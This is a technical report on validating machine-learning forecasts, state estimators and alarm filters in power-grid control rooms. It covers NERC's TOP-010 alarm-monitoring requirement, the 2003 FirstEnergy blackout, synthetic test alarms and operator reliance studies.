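A time-series foundation model is trained on a very large collection of data from many fields, and engineers can then apply it to a grid with little or no further training. The data from other fields may include enough sudden changes to improve the model's uncertainty estimates. Results so far are encouraging for ordinary conditions, but there is little evidence for extreme ones.

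*FETS Benchmark* (2026) ranked models on a range of energy data. Chronos-2, a foundation model, came first for both single-value and probabilistic forecasts when given weather and other related inputs. The probabilistic score rewards calibration and sharpness together, so a high rank does not establish that 90% intervals cover 90% of outcomes overall, let alone during a storm.

*Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (Za'ter and Hodge, 2026) includes interval calibration in its tests of load, wind and solar power forecasts for Texas. The data come from 2017 and 2018, before the winter storm of February 2021, and the wind and solar figures are calculated from weather records rather than metered. A good result on those data would be weak evidence of how the forecasts would perform in a storm that severe.

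Somers comes closest to a test in difficult weather. TabPFN v3, a foundation model for data in tables, had reliable day-ahead intervals across all three groups of forecast wind speed at both farms. It gained little from conformal correction, which is an advantage over the models that needed it. But the 55% coverage in unexpectedly high winds is a pooled figure for all six methods, so it does not show how TabPFN performed on its own. Pretraining could not enable TabPFN to detect an error in the weather forecast it was given.

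### Data centres as a change in demand

Large data centres change the normal pattern of demand. *Long-Term Operational Planning Using Scenario-Based System Load Forecasting* (2026) reports that Dominion Energy serves about 5,000 MW of data-centre load, 15–20% of its system's demand. Outside the summer, this load depends relatively little on temperature, which is one of the main inputs to most demand forecasts. A model trained before the data centres arrived could therefore overestimate the effect of a cold morning and underestimate demand on a mild one.

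After such a change in the AI cluster that Yao and colleagues studied, the forecast intervals covered too few outcomes. In mid-May 2021, the average number of processors in use rose from about 250 to 350. About 61% of the training period came before the rise, and the whole test period came after it. At 24 hours ahead, the tree model's 90% intervals covered 63.4% of outcomes. An online correction that used the past 14 days of errors, grouped by how busy and volatile the cluster was, raised coverage to 87.3%.

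A neural network in the same study covered 87.6% without any correction. Its inputs included the previous 24 hours, so it could respond to the new level of use, and its intervals were twice as wide as the tree model's. The correction widened the network's intervals by 16% and barely improved coverage. Yao and colleagues call the correction "a safety net with a small cost", which seems fair. However, the cluster averaged only 31 kW, and its largest five-minute change was 28 kW. A site with thousands of times that load might be steadier because many jobs overlap, or more volatile if one training job occupies most of it.

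An interval for each hour also does not show how much reserve to hold for a whole day. That depends on the largest error during the day, and therefore on how errors follow one another. Yao and colleagues first simulated each hour's error independently. Although the hourly forecasts were well calibrated, the simulated days contained too many extreme swings. The method set aside 9.4 kW of reserve, more than the target required, since it fell short on 3.3% of occasions against a target of 10%. Reproducing the order of past errors cut the reserve to 7.6 kW, with a shortfall rate of 7.6%.

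When a change has a known date, engineers can discard the forecast errors from before it. Li examined such a case in Australia's electricity market, which moved to five-minute settlement on 1 October 2021. A 90% interval fixed before the change covered only 51.5% of the next 400 days. An interval restarted from an empty set of errors improves slowly, because the gap between actual and stated coverage only halves when the number of new errors quadruples. In simulations of a large shift, the restarted interval's coverage was within 3.5 percentage points of 90% on average at the 50th forecast, compared with 5.2 for the best of five methods that did not use the date. A control room could discard its earlier errors on the day a large data centre connects, but a site that adds load over many months has no single date to use.

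Sudden disconnections are harder to forecast because they have no scheduled date. NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) describes numerous events since 2022 in which data centres and other computing sites disconnected from the eastern and Texas grids, and planning studies had not predicted these losses. Those studies are not operating forecasts, and NERC does not attribute the misses to learned models. But a demand forecast based on weather, the calendar and recent load would probably miss the same events, because none of those inputs shows that a grid fault is about to make a site switch to its own backup power.

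The papers include a draft alert with seven recommended but non-mandatory actions. Under one, Transmission Operators, Balancing Authorities and Reliability Coordinators would set up direct communication with computing sites. Under another, planners would collect each site's expected maximum rate of change in megawatts per minute and the settings of the equipment that could disconnect it. Past forecast errors cannot supply this information. A control room with this information could show a possible disconnection as a separate case, such as 20,000 MW ± 400 MW if every site stays connected and about 18,500 MW if one group disconnects. Widening the interval to ±1,500 MW would be worse because it would also include a 1,500 MW rise in demand, which no disconnection could cause.

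## Monitoring the alarm processor when alarms are filtered by a model

System Operators often rely on alarms to know which forecasts and state estimates need attention. If the alarm processor fails, the screen can look the same as on a quiet day, so R4 of TOP-010 requires a monitor that notifies them of the failure. The monitor works well when a program has stopped, but it may miss a learned filter that hides an important alarm while running normally.

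### Heartbeats and watchdogs

The official report on the 2003 blackout, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, describes two kinds of alarm. A status alarm shows that a device such as a breaker has changed position. A limit alarm shows that a measurement has crossed a preset limit, such as 500 MW of flow on line A. The alarm processor takes new readings from a queue, checks them for both conditions and sends any alarms to the displays, loudspeakers and log. If it gets stuck on one item, everything behind it waits and the operators get no new alarms.

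A heartbeat is a signal that the alarm processor sends at regular intervals to a separate monitor. The monitor raises a warning if

t − t_last > T

where t is the present time, t_last is the time of the last heartbeat and T is the timeout. A watchdog is a countdown timer that the program has to keep resetting, and it raises a warning or restarts the program if it reaches zero.

With a heartbeat every 10 seconds and a timeout of 35 seconds, the warning comes 25 to 35 seconds after a stall. A 15-second timeout would be faster, but a single lost heartbeat would trigger a false warning. If 1 in 1,000 heartbeats were lost at random, that would happen about nine times a day. With the 35-second timeout, a false warning would require three losses in a row, which would happen about once in 300 years.

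The alarm processor should send its heartbeat, the regular signal used to check that it is working, only after it finishes a batch of readings, whether or not the batch produced an alarm. A heartbeat from a separate timer can continue while the part of the program that handles alarms is stuck. The failure warning also needs its own route to the operator's desk, because an "alarm processor failed" message in the ordinary alarm queue will wait behind the item that caused the stall.

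### FirstEnergy's 88 minutes without alarms

On 14 August 2003, the Ohio control room of the utility FirstEnergy lost its alarms without the operators knowing:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | Last valid alarm |
| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line trips and reconnects, with no alarm |
| 14:41 | The main server running the alarm program fails, and a backup takes over |
| 14:54 | The backup fails |
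| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line trips |
| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server, but the alarms stay frozen |
| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line trips |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton trips and stays out of service |
| 15:42 | An operator tells IT staff that the alarms are not working |

FirstEnergy's analysis suggested that the program stalled while processing one alarm, and new data then built up and overflowed its input buffers. Most of the control system kept collecting valid readings and sending them to neighbouring organisations. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility, AEP, called about the first Star–South Canton trip. FirstEnergy had no alarm for it, and its operator dismissed the information.

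The backup server did not help because the alarm program was still stalled when it moved there. Both server failures triggered automatic pages to IT staff, who did not tell the operators. When IT staff restarted the main server, its diagnostics showed that all the expected processes were running, so they believed they had fixed the problem.

A monitor that checked only whether the server was running would have given its first warning at 14:41 and reported the server as running again at 15:08. A heartbeat signal sent after each completed batch would have stopped soon after 14:14, about 50 minutes before the Harding–Chamberlin line tripped. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force noted that engineers can set up an alarm system to report its own failure, and that FirstEnergy's system did not do this.

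Alarms can also be missing because a tool that feeds the alarm processor has stopped. Earlier that day, an analyst at MISO switched off the trigger that ran the state estimator every five minutes, corrected a line's status and forgot to switch the trigger back on. The estimator produced a good solution at 13:00, and staff discovered at about 14:40 that it was no longer running automatically. A 15-minute timeout on its results would have exposed the mistake by about 13:15. R4 covers only the alarm processor, so organisations have to decide for themselves whether to apply the same monitoring to the tools that feed it.

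### How "independent" left the requirement

The first draft of TOP-010, dated 8 September 2015, called for an "independent alarm process monitor" in its alarm requirement, R7. NERC defined this as a monitor that would not fail at the same time as the alarm processor. Several commenters asked for clarification, and some asked whether the monitor had to be separate from the energy management system, the set of control-room programs that includes SCADA and the alarm processor.

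The drafting team removed "independent" from the second draft in December 2015. NERC explained that the monitor could be an application within the monitoring system or a separate component, and that an organisation could use the energy management system itself. But the rationale kept the old definition's condition that the monitor "must not fail with a simultaneous failure" of the alarm processor. The first draft had one severity level, for not using a monitor at all, and the second added another for having a monitor that did not notify System Operators of a failure.

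The change was therefore smaller than it looks, but it moved the condition from the requirement to explanatory text. An auditor who found both programs on one server could cite only the rationale, not the text of R4. If the server then failed and no notification reached the System Operators, the organisation would violate R4, but only after the failure the condition was meant to guard against.

The explanatory text is also inconsistent about which failures the monitor must survive. In the 2020 version, NERC advises organisations to design the monitor so that it keeps working if the alarm processor stalls. A second program on the same server could meet that condition, since it can keep running when the alarm processor stalls. It would not meet the stricter condition in the rationale, because both programs would stop if the server lost power.

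R4 does not set a timeout either, so an organisation could choose 30 seconds or 30 minutes. The 2008 task force had recommended a minimum availability for alarm tools, but R4 requires only that operators know about a failure. One group of commenters wanted a written operating process to cover the monitor, and NERC replied that it did not intend to require this. R4 therefore doesn't require anyone to plan what staff will do after the notification.

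### Faults that can affect both programs

An alarm processor and its monitor can share several parts:

| Shared part | What can go wrong | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Both programs stop together | Run the monitor on another machine |
| Network or display | The monitor detects the stall, but the warning does not reach the desk | Use a separate light or sounder |
| Clock | The clock stops, so the last heartbeat never appears to get older | Measure elapsed time on the monitor's own hardware |
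| Data feed | Both programs run correctly on frozen readings | Check the age of the readings |

If the last heartbeat arrived at 14:14:00 and the shared clock froze at 14:14:20, the monitor would keep calculating an age of 20 seconds and never reach a 35-second timeout. A frozen data feed is a data quality problem under R1 and R2, because neither the alarm processor nor its monitor has failed.

FirstEnergy's screens also slowed, at times taking up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual one to three. Paper charts driven by the same computers kept scrolling, but the pens drew flat lines at the last valid readings, and the investigators found no sign that any operator noticed. A warning sent through those screens could have arrived late or not at all. One solution is a device at the desk that receives a regular "monitor working" signal and turns red when the signal stops, so that it shows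 the loss of the monitor or the network as well as a stall.

Redundant equipment does not remove the need for such a device. The version of IRO-002-5 that NERC proposed in 2017 for Reliability Coordinators covers alarm management systems and requires redundant infrastructure. FirstEnergy had a redundant server, but the fault was copied to it.

### A filter that works normally and hides an alarm

There is a good case for filtering alarms. At about 15:00 on the day of the blackout, MISO's contingency analysis showed several hundred violations. MISO also received alarms for breaker trips on FirstEnergy's system, but its operators missed them. They had to look up which line each breaker belonged to and, if MISO didn't specifically monitor that line, look up which monitored group of lines it affected. A tool that grouped those alarms under the name of the line might have made the problem obvious.

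A learned filter can group alarms that seem to have one cause, rank them by importance or suppress those it classifies as unimportant. Each function can hide an alarm. Grouping can place a line trip under a heading such as "communications fault", ranking can push it off the first screen, and suppression can remove it from the display. The filter still finishes every batch on time in all these cases, so the heartbeat continues.

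Two of the three FirstEnergy lines show how reasonable patterns in past data could mislead a filter. Harding–Chamberlin was carrying only 44% of its rating when it touched a tree and tripped. A model that learned to rank line trips by loading would have put it near the bottom of the list, although its loss pushed more power onto other lines. Star–South Canton touched a tree three times from 14:27 onwards and reconnected each time before it stayed out. A model trained to suppress alarms that clear within seconds would have hidden the first sign of trouble on that line.

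### Does R4 cover a wrongly hidden alarm?

Parts of the drafting record support a broad reading of "failure". Hydro-Québec asked what would happen if an IT problem brought down SCADA. NERC replied that the aim was for the System Operator to know when alarm functions had failed, "regardless of the reason". That reply concerned the matching requirement for Reliability Coordinators, but NERC referred to it when the same question came up about TOP-010. NERC's *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2016) also says that real-time monitoring may include alerts when monitoring capabilities "degrade or become unavailable", and a filter that hides critical alarms has arguably degraded.

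Other replies from the drafting team support a narrower reading. The team described the benefit as making operators aware when alarming is "unavailable", a word that does not describe a filter that shows 599 of 600 alarms. It also rejected a proposal from the City and County of San Francisco to refer to failure of the "alarm system", which would more clearly have included a filter. That rejection is weak evidence, though, because the team's stated concern was that the new wording might not clearly require a monitoring capability.

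The strongest argument for the narrow reading is practical. If every wrongly hidden alarm were a failure, the monitor would have to recognise each one, and a program that could do this would be a better filter than the one it was monitoring. It seems more workable to call a single misclassification an error and the loss of a whole function a failure, such as when the filter no longer passes any alarms or any line trips. An organisation can detect the loss of a function, but only with a monitor that checks more than whether the program is running. R4 does not clearly require such a monitor. The evidence NERC suggests for R4 includes system specifications, from which an auditor could learn how the monitor was designed but not whether it could detect a faulty filter.

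### Sending a test alarm through the whole chain

The most direct check is a synthetic alarm. Engineers add a dummy measurement to the telemetry and push it over its limit every ten minutes. A separate program checks that the alarm appears on the operator's display within one minute. The test covers the data link, alarm processor, filter and display together, so it could detect a stall that a badly designed heartbeat missed. At FirstEnergy, it would have given a warning by about 14:26, roughly 40 minutes before the Harding–Chamberlin trip.

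If the filter stops passing alarms completely, the next test starts up to 10 minutes later and takes one minute to fail. The delay is therefore between 1 and 11 minutes, with an average of 6. It is much longer if the filter hides only some alarms. Suppose it hides a share p of alarms like the test alarm, depending on what else is happening on the grid, and that the tests are independent. The average number of tests up to and including the first failure is 1/p, so the average delay in minutes is

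5 + 10 × (1/p − 1) + 1

| Share of such alarms hidden | Average delay before a test fails |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6 minutes |
| 50% | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 96 minutes |
| 1% | 16.6 hours |

In theory, testing every minute would cut the 96 minutes to about 10.5. The actual reduction would be smaller because consecutive tests would run under nearly the same conditions.

Passing these tests is weak evidence that a filter will handle unfamiliar alarms correctly. A filter with fixed coefficients always gives the same output for the same input, so the 4,320 tests in a 30-day month could amount to one test repeated 4,320 times. Suppose that a control room has 10,000 important alarms over several years, and 100 of them are unlike anything in the training data. If the filter hides 0.05% of the familiar alarms and 30% of the unfamiliar ones, it hides about 5 familiar alarms and 30 unfamiliar ones. Tests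 based on familiar alarms would show a pass rate of 99.95%, even though six in seven of the hidden alarms would be unfamiliar.

If test alarms enter the training data, the model may also learn to recognise the dummy point's name and always display its alarm, which makes the test too easy. Engineers can instead replay real past alarms with their ordinary names. It is safer to do this through a copy of the filter, because replaying them on the live display could lead an operator to act on an event that is not happening. The dummy alarm can then be kept for testing the live chain. The replay should include busy periods, since a filter may display a line trip on a quiet night but hide it during a storm.

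Engineers can estimate how a filter will perform on new alarms by leaving one type of event out of training and then testing the filter on it, as Hu and Cheng did with their detector for PMU data. Their detector does not filter alarms, but it labelled some real events as non-events, and a filter that relied on those labels would have hidden them.

### Checking the alarms that operators did not see

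Counts can reveal a fault without any test signal. Every raw alarm should end up in one of three places:

raw alarms = displayed + grouped + suppressed

If 600 alarms enter the filter and the three totals add up to 598, the software has lost two. A sudden change in the proportions is also a warning, such as when a filter that usually suppresses 70% of alarms starts suppressing 95%. But wrongly suppressing one critical alarm out of 600 changes the suppressed share by only 0.17 percentage points, which nobody would notice.

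To detect a stalled alarm processor, engineers need to take the first count from the data going into it. If they had counted alarms leaving FirstEnergy's stalled processor, both sides of the equation would have been zero and the failure would not have shown. SCADA was still collecting breaker positions, so a separate program could have compared changes in those positions with the number of new alarms.

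A bypass rule protects alarms that engineers already know are critical. For example, a fixed rule placed before the filter could send every trip of a 345-kilovolt line straight to the display. It would have shown the Harding–Chamberlin trip even though the line was lightly loaded, and the first Star–South Canton trip even though the line reconnected. The notification from the alarm process monitor should also bypass the filter, or the model could suppress the warning about its own failure.

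Bypass rules work only for events that engineers anticipated and for equipment that the software identifies correctly. In 2003, MISO's state estimator had no automatic link to the status of two lines that were out of service. A bypass rule that needed those links would not have displayed the lines' trips either. A long list of rules also brings back the flood of alarms that the filter was meant to reduce.

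Engineers can look for other mistakes by reviewing a random sample of suppressed alarms. Suppose the filter suppresses 2,000 alarms a day, two of them critical, and staff review 100. The chance of finding at least one critical alarm is about 10% on any day and 95% over 30 days. Finding none in a month would therefore be fairly strong evidence that the filter was not suppressing two critical alarms a day, though finding none on a single day would mean little. The filter could still be suppressing one a week, since a month of reviews would have less than a 20% chance of finding any of those. Staff could find mistakes faster if they also reviewed alarms that the model was least sure about or that were unlike its training data.

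Missed alarms should be measured as a share of critical alarms, not of suppressed alarms. In this example, the filter was right about 99.9% of the alarms it suppressed, but if there were only ten critical alarms that day, it missed 20% of them. Engineers can measure this missed-alarm rate by checking whether operators saw an alarm for each outage in the equipment outage log. The check covers every logged outage instead of a sample, but it leaves out limit alarms and any event that the log missed. Like sampling, it finds errors after the event, so it can help improve the filter but cannot provide the prompt notice that R4 is meant to give.

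When staff discover a fault in real time through a test alarm or a count, they can switch the filter off and work from the full list, with the bypass alarms at the top. This is possible only if the system keeps every raw alarm and staff can disable the filter without restarting anything else. FirstEnergy's staff did not have that option. After 15:42 they discussed a full restart of the energy management system, which later turned out to be the only way to restore the alarms. They decided against it because the grid was already precarious and the restart would have left the operators with even fewer tools until it finished.

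## Turning a quality score into a warning an operator can use

A residual or a recent forecast error becomes a useful warning only after engineers decide which values are acceptable, what the screen will show when a value is not, and what staff should then do. These decisions correspond to the criteria, indication and action in TOP-010. A control room could write them as follows for two learned tools (the thresholds are invented):

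| | Learned state estimator | Learned load forecast, two hours ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity | Gap between a line's meter and an estimate made without that meter | Average error of the last three five-minute values |
| Threshold | More than 50 MW, and enough to change whether a contingency causes an overload | More than 300 MW in either direction |
| Validation | Replay of past days with frozen readings added | Replay of days left out of training, including storms |
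| Screen | Both results, the line's limit and the name of the meter | Direction of the error, widened range and available generation |
| Action | Plan for the higher flow and telephone the substation; change to the conventional estimator if several lines disagree | Change generation, compare with a simple benchmark and contact large customers |

### A learned state estimator

Line A's frozen meter again reads 340 MW, while the learned estimator, run without that meter, estimates the flow at 395 MW. If the estimator's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15 MW, only 0.1% are larger than 3.29 × 15 ≈ 50 MW, so the 55 MW gap exceeds the threshold.

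A 50 MW threshold alone would still produce too many warnings. With 300 similar metered lines and a new estimate every five minutes, it would give about 300 × 288 × 0.001 ≈ 86 false warnings a day. Most would be for lines with plenty of spare capacity, where a 50 MW error would not change any decision.

The second part of the threshold removes most of these false warnings. If line B failed, 120 MW of its flow would move to line A. Line A would then carry 340 + 120 = 460 MW according to the meter, or 395 + 120 = 515 MW according to the estimate. The 500 MW limit lies between the two, so the System Operator needs to know about the disagreement. If only three of the 300 lines are this close to a limit, false warnings fall to slightly less than one a day. The other disagreements can go on a list for support engineers.

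The program must repeat this comparison for every contingency that the meter affects. For example, a frozen meter on line B could hide an overload on line A, because the calculation moves 40% of B's flow to A. The warning does not cover lines without a working meter, because they have no gap to measure.

To test the threshold, engineers can replay past days and freeze one meter's reading at a time, choosing cases where the frozen reading hides an overload. Suppose the warning appears in 250 of 300 cases, or 83%. The rate could still be 95% for familiar line configurations (190 of 200 cases) and 60% for unfamiliar ones (60 of 100). In that case, the written process should make the conventional estimator the main tool whenever the configuration is unfamiliar.

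When the warning appears, the System Operator plans for 515 MW and identifies a generator whose output could be changed to reduce the flow on line A by at least 15 MW, while a colleague telephones the substation. Preparing for an overload that does not exist usually does less harm than missing a real one. If the substation confirms 340 MW, the estimator was wrong, and support staff keep the case for future tests. If several lines disagree at once, a change in the grid's layout is a likely cause, and staff switch to the conventional estimator. If that does not converge within the time limit in the written process, they start an alternative assessment.

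### A learned load forecast

A load forecast is easier to act on when the screen compares it with the available generation. Suppose a forecast issued at 14:00 predicts demand of 20,000 MW ± 400 MW at 16:00, when 20,800 MW of generation will be available. That leaves 400 MW to spare even at the top of the range. By 14:15, demand has exceeded the forecast's first three values by 330, 340 and 380 MW. The average error is 350 MW, which is above the 300 MW threshold.

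Engineers can use the replay of past days to set a new range. If the average error crossed the threshold in 0.1% of checks, a year of five-minute records contains about 105 such checks. Engineers can look up demand two hours after each one. If demand was no more than 900 MW above the forecast in 90% of them, the new upper end of the range is 20,900 MW. This figure is rough because consecutive checks share two of their three errors, so the 105 checks may represent only a few dozen separate episodes.

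The screen would then show that demand has been 350 MW above forecast for 15 minutes and could reach 20,900 MW at 16:00, which would leave available generation 100 MW short. The System Operator can arrange another 100 MW from a unit that can start in time. Staff can also check whether a simple benchmark, such as the same hour last week adjusted for today's error, gives a similar figure.

The action an operator needs to take depends on whether the forecast is too high or too low. If a group of data centres using 1,500 MW disconnected, one five-minute value would be 1,500 MW too high. Even if the two earlier values were exact, the average error would reach 500 MW at the next check and cross the same threshold. The System Operator would need to reduce generation, but a display that showed only "forecast quality: low" would not distinguish this from a shortage.

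A forecast that was always 150 MW too low would never trigger the warning. Engineers need a separate weekly check for that kind of bias, and its result should go to the staff who decide when to retrain the model. R3 does not apply to Balancing Authorities, so their use of any of these forecast criteria would be voluntary.

### Numbers, colours, ranges, reasons and withheld results

The disagreement on line A could appear on the screen in several forms:

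| Form | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Confidence 87% | It is unclear what the percentage refers to |
| Colour | Line A turns amber | Hides the size and cause of the problem |
| Range | 460–515 MW, limit 500 MW | May assume that past errors are still a good guide |
| Stated reason | Line A's meter is 55 MW below the estimate | Takes time to read |
| Withheld result | No result: use the conventional estimator | Removes results that may be right |

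A confidence of 87% could mean that 87% of past results with the same score were within 25 MW of the true flow. It could also be a raw output of the neural network that nobody has compared with actual errors. Only the first meaning is useful to a System Operator, who still has to work out whether an error of 25 MW matters on this line.

Colour is the quickest form to scan. ERCOT says operators must respond quickly to changes on the grid, and CIGRE lists data overload and growing cognitive load among the challenges operators face. However, colour changes abruptly at its threshold. If the threshold is 50 MW, gaps of 49 and 51 MW are almost equally strong evidence of a fault, but only the second would mark the line as suspect. Using colour to draw attention, with the range and the reason next to it, would probably work better than any of the three alone.

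A stated reason helps the System Operator choose an action, such as telephoning about a bad meter or using a different tool for an unfamiliar layout. The survey *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) argues that power-system operators need to understand both a recommendation and the assumptions and computational path behind it. The reason should come directly from the check that raised the warning, because a language model asked to explain the warning afterwards could give a plausible explanation unrelated to the actual cause.

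Withholding a result prevents anyone from relying on it, but because real problems are rare, most of the results a sensitive detector withheld would be good. Withholding is best kept for clearly unusable results, such as a state that violates power balance by a wide margin, or for times when a working alternative is ready. In other cases, a doubtful estimate with a clear warning may be better than a blank screen.

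Ranges can also improve a tool's advice. GridOptions, a decision-support tool used in a transmission control room, offers operators a set of plans for relieving congestion. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes it as one of the first AI-based tools of its kind in a control room, and argues that such tools need uncertainty quantification for people to trust them to the right degree. A simple way to do this would be to test each plan at both ends of the range. A plan that took 10 MW off line A would leave a flow of 450–505 MW after the loss of B, which might still be an overload. A plan that took off 30 MW would leave 430–485 MW, which is safe anywhere in that range.

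### Measuring whether a warning changes decisions

The best way to choose between these displays is to test them with operators, because a warning that looks clear to its designer may not change what operators do. The most relevant recent experiments come from other fields, so their methods are more useful to a control room than their findings.

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares two ways of explaining alerts about cyberattacks on drones. The study measures trust with a questionnaire and reliance by recording each operator's decision before and after using the interface. It calculates how often operators switched to the AI's answer when they should have, and how often they kept their own when they should have.

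Suppose a System Operator judges 100 cases alone and then sees the tool's answer:

| First judgement | Tool | Cases | Operator's final judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 65 | All 65 right |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Switches in 15, so 15 right |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Keeps own answer in 4, so 4 right |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | None right |

The tool seems to help overall, since the operator gets 75 cases right alone and 84 with it. However, the operator also gave up six correct judgements because the tool was wrong. On the two reliance measures, the operator switched in 75% of the cases where switching was right (15 of 20), but kept a correct answer in only 40% of the cases where the tool was wrong (4 of 10).

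A display with stronger warnings might change these figures to 55% and 80%. The operator would then get 65 + 11 + 8 = 84 cases right, the same total as before, so an experiment that reported only accuracy would show no difference between the displays. But the stronger warnings would help if the tool's errors tended to hide overloads, and would do harm if the operator's own errors tended to hide them.

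*Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025) compares an augmented-reality view with a flat map, using a simulated AI whose errors the researchers control. In each set of eight trials, the AI suggests the best target five times, a poorer one twice and the worst one once. With half credit for the poorer target and none for the worst, its average accuracy is 0.75. The researchers tell participants that the AI's "suggestions" may be wrong, but do not tell them its accuracy or give feedback after each trial. This makes it easier to attribute differences in reliance to the displays.

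A control room differs from this set-up in two important ways. Participants who receive imperfect advice in three of eight trials have good reason to stay alert, while a System Operator might see a thousand correct results before a wrong one. System Operators also learn from experience with the tool. In expert interviews about a prototype, reported in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), one participant felt more confident by the third use. Several said explanations increased their trust, while three were wary because an error could harm patients or staff. The study is qualitative and does not establish whether the added confidence was justified. Familiarity could make an operator more confident in a tool that had not become more accurate.

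Testing rare errors on grid operators would take many participants. Suppose each System Operator in a simulator receives one wrong result, half of them with a plain display and half with a range. If the range cut the share who accepted the wrong result from 40% to 20%, the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level would be

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.4 − 0.2)² ≈ 79

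That makes 158 operators. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of primary and backup transmission control centres in the United States at about 140, so the experiment would need more than one operator per centre. Showing each operator several wrong results would reduce the number of participants needed, but the errors would no longer be rare. A smaller study could still test whether operators understand a display, as they should before anyone relies on it.

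### Guidance from NERC, EPRI and government agencies

NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations calls for tools that warn users when inputs do not match the patterns in the training data and that defer to people when conditions are outside the tool's valid range. It also notes that many confidence intervals assume the data still follow the old distribution. The forecast interval that stayed at ±400 MW after 1,500 MW of demand disconnected has this weakness.

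The white paper is guidance, so an auditor could not cite an organisation for ignoring it. An organisation could still base its R3 criteria on it, for example by treating an unfamiliar input as a quality problem even when every reading is valid. Having the machine-learning tool defer to operators works only if they have a fallback tool ready.

NERC may turn to binding rules later. In its draft *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026), dated 5 August, NERC expects most of its work over the next three years to focus on large computing loads, cloud technologies, AI tools and its new process for writing standards. The plan lists nine projects to finish before changing to that process, including one on computing loads and one on cloud services, but none on AI tools.

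The new process should be fully in place in the second half of 2027. NERC says past projects needed two ballots on average, while current ones are heading towards at least three. A mandatory standard for AI tools before 2028 therefore looks unlikely. NERC is postponing its ten-year reviews of existing standards until the new process is ready. FERC approved TOP-010-1 in September 2016, so its review could be among those postponed, depending on when NERC starts counting the ten years.

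EPRI's SAFERai.power initiative, launched in 2026, may produce practical material sooner. According to T&D World, it will provide a risk framework covering failure modes, levels of autonomy and guardrails; templates for documenting the risks of an AI system; and an open-source assessment toolkit. Both the vendor and the utility using the system would fill in the templates. A Transmission Operator that buys a learned estimator without access to the model could then ask for the vendor's test results in a standard form.

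The initiative has more than 25 founding members, including NERC, PJM, MISO and technology companies such as Microsoft and NVIDIA. Their involvement makes vendors more likely to use the templates, but it also means that companies selling AI products are helping to shape how utilities assess those products. The initiative's value for TOP-010 will depend on whether the templates include fields for measured error rates or only for descriptions of risks and safeguards.

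CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives broader advice on AI in the systems that run physical equipment across critical infrastructure. CISA published it on 3 December with agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The American Hospital Association (2025) summarises its four principles: understand the risks of AI, assess the business case and the risks to data, set up governance and assurance, and build safety and security into the systems. The risks CISA names include models that drift over time and bypassed safety processes. Both risks apply to control rooms, but the principles are too general to determine whether a threshold should be 50 MW or 100 MW.

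### Should the standard require a validated error rate?

Under R3, each Transmission Operator writes its own criteria, and a weak criterion can meet the requirement as written. The alternative is to require evidence of how often a machine-learning tool is wrong, or of how often the organisation's checks detect its errors.

NAES, a services company for the power industry, argues that companies should review AI tools through the same compliance process as other tools that affect reliability. It would assess each use of a tool by the data, the output, the staff who review that output and the consequences of an error. This approach supports leaving the criteria to the organisation, which knows its own grid and how its staff use the tool. The tests on Slovenian data and a simulated grid also showed that a quality score that works on one grid can fail on another.

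A fixed national limit would also require NERC to decide which errors count, since a state estimator with a low average error could still miss a critical overload. If the limit applied only to machine-learning tools, NERC would have to define them and explain why conventional estimators, which can also be wrong, were exempt.

Testing one tool at a time would also miss problems that arise between organisations. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes thousands of simulations in which overall performance began to decline as more grid operators gained AI capabilities. Operators without AI struggled to respond to the unexpected moves of those who had it.

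The strongest argument for validation is that learned tools can change or fail without any visible sign. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a vendor's update can alter a tool's behaviour without changing the baseline that CIP-010, a NERC cybersecurity standard, requires companies to track. Last year's test results would then be for a different model. RAND also warns that AI could make erratic decisions in emergencies that its training data represent poorly, which is when a System Operator most needs to know the tool's limits. NAES and Ampyx Cyber both have a commercial interest in how companies approach compliance.

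Regulators outside NERC are also examining utilities' use of AI. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* includes a report on a New York audit that cites risk in a "growing dependency".

Proving a low error rate takes many tests. If a tool misses 1% of overloads, the chance that it misses none in 300 independent tests is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%. An organisation would need about 300 tests without a miss to claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below 1%. To claim a rate below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000. No control room has recorded that many severe storms, so most of the cases would have to come from simulation, and an error in the network model would affect both the tool and its test. Choi and colleagues call for rigorous testing and validation of generative AI in grid operations. For rare events, the quality of the simulated cases would probably limit the evidence more than computing time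 would.

A requirement to measure would be easier to justify than a fixed maximum. Each organisation could define the errors that matter for its grid, test how often its own criteria detect them, and repeat the test after every model update or major change in layout. NERC could apply the requirement to both conventional and machine-learning tools. It would still burden small organisations, since even PJM abandoned a promising model because it had no staff to maintain it. Shared test cases could reduce the work.

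Auditors could also examine how well a criterion performs in tests, not just whether it exists. For example, a criterion that accepted any result from the past five minutes would detect none of 300 frozen meters that each hid an overload.
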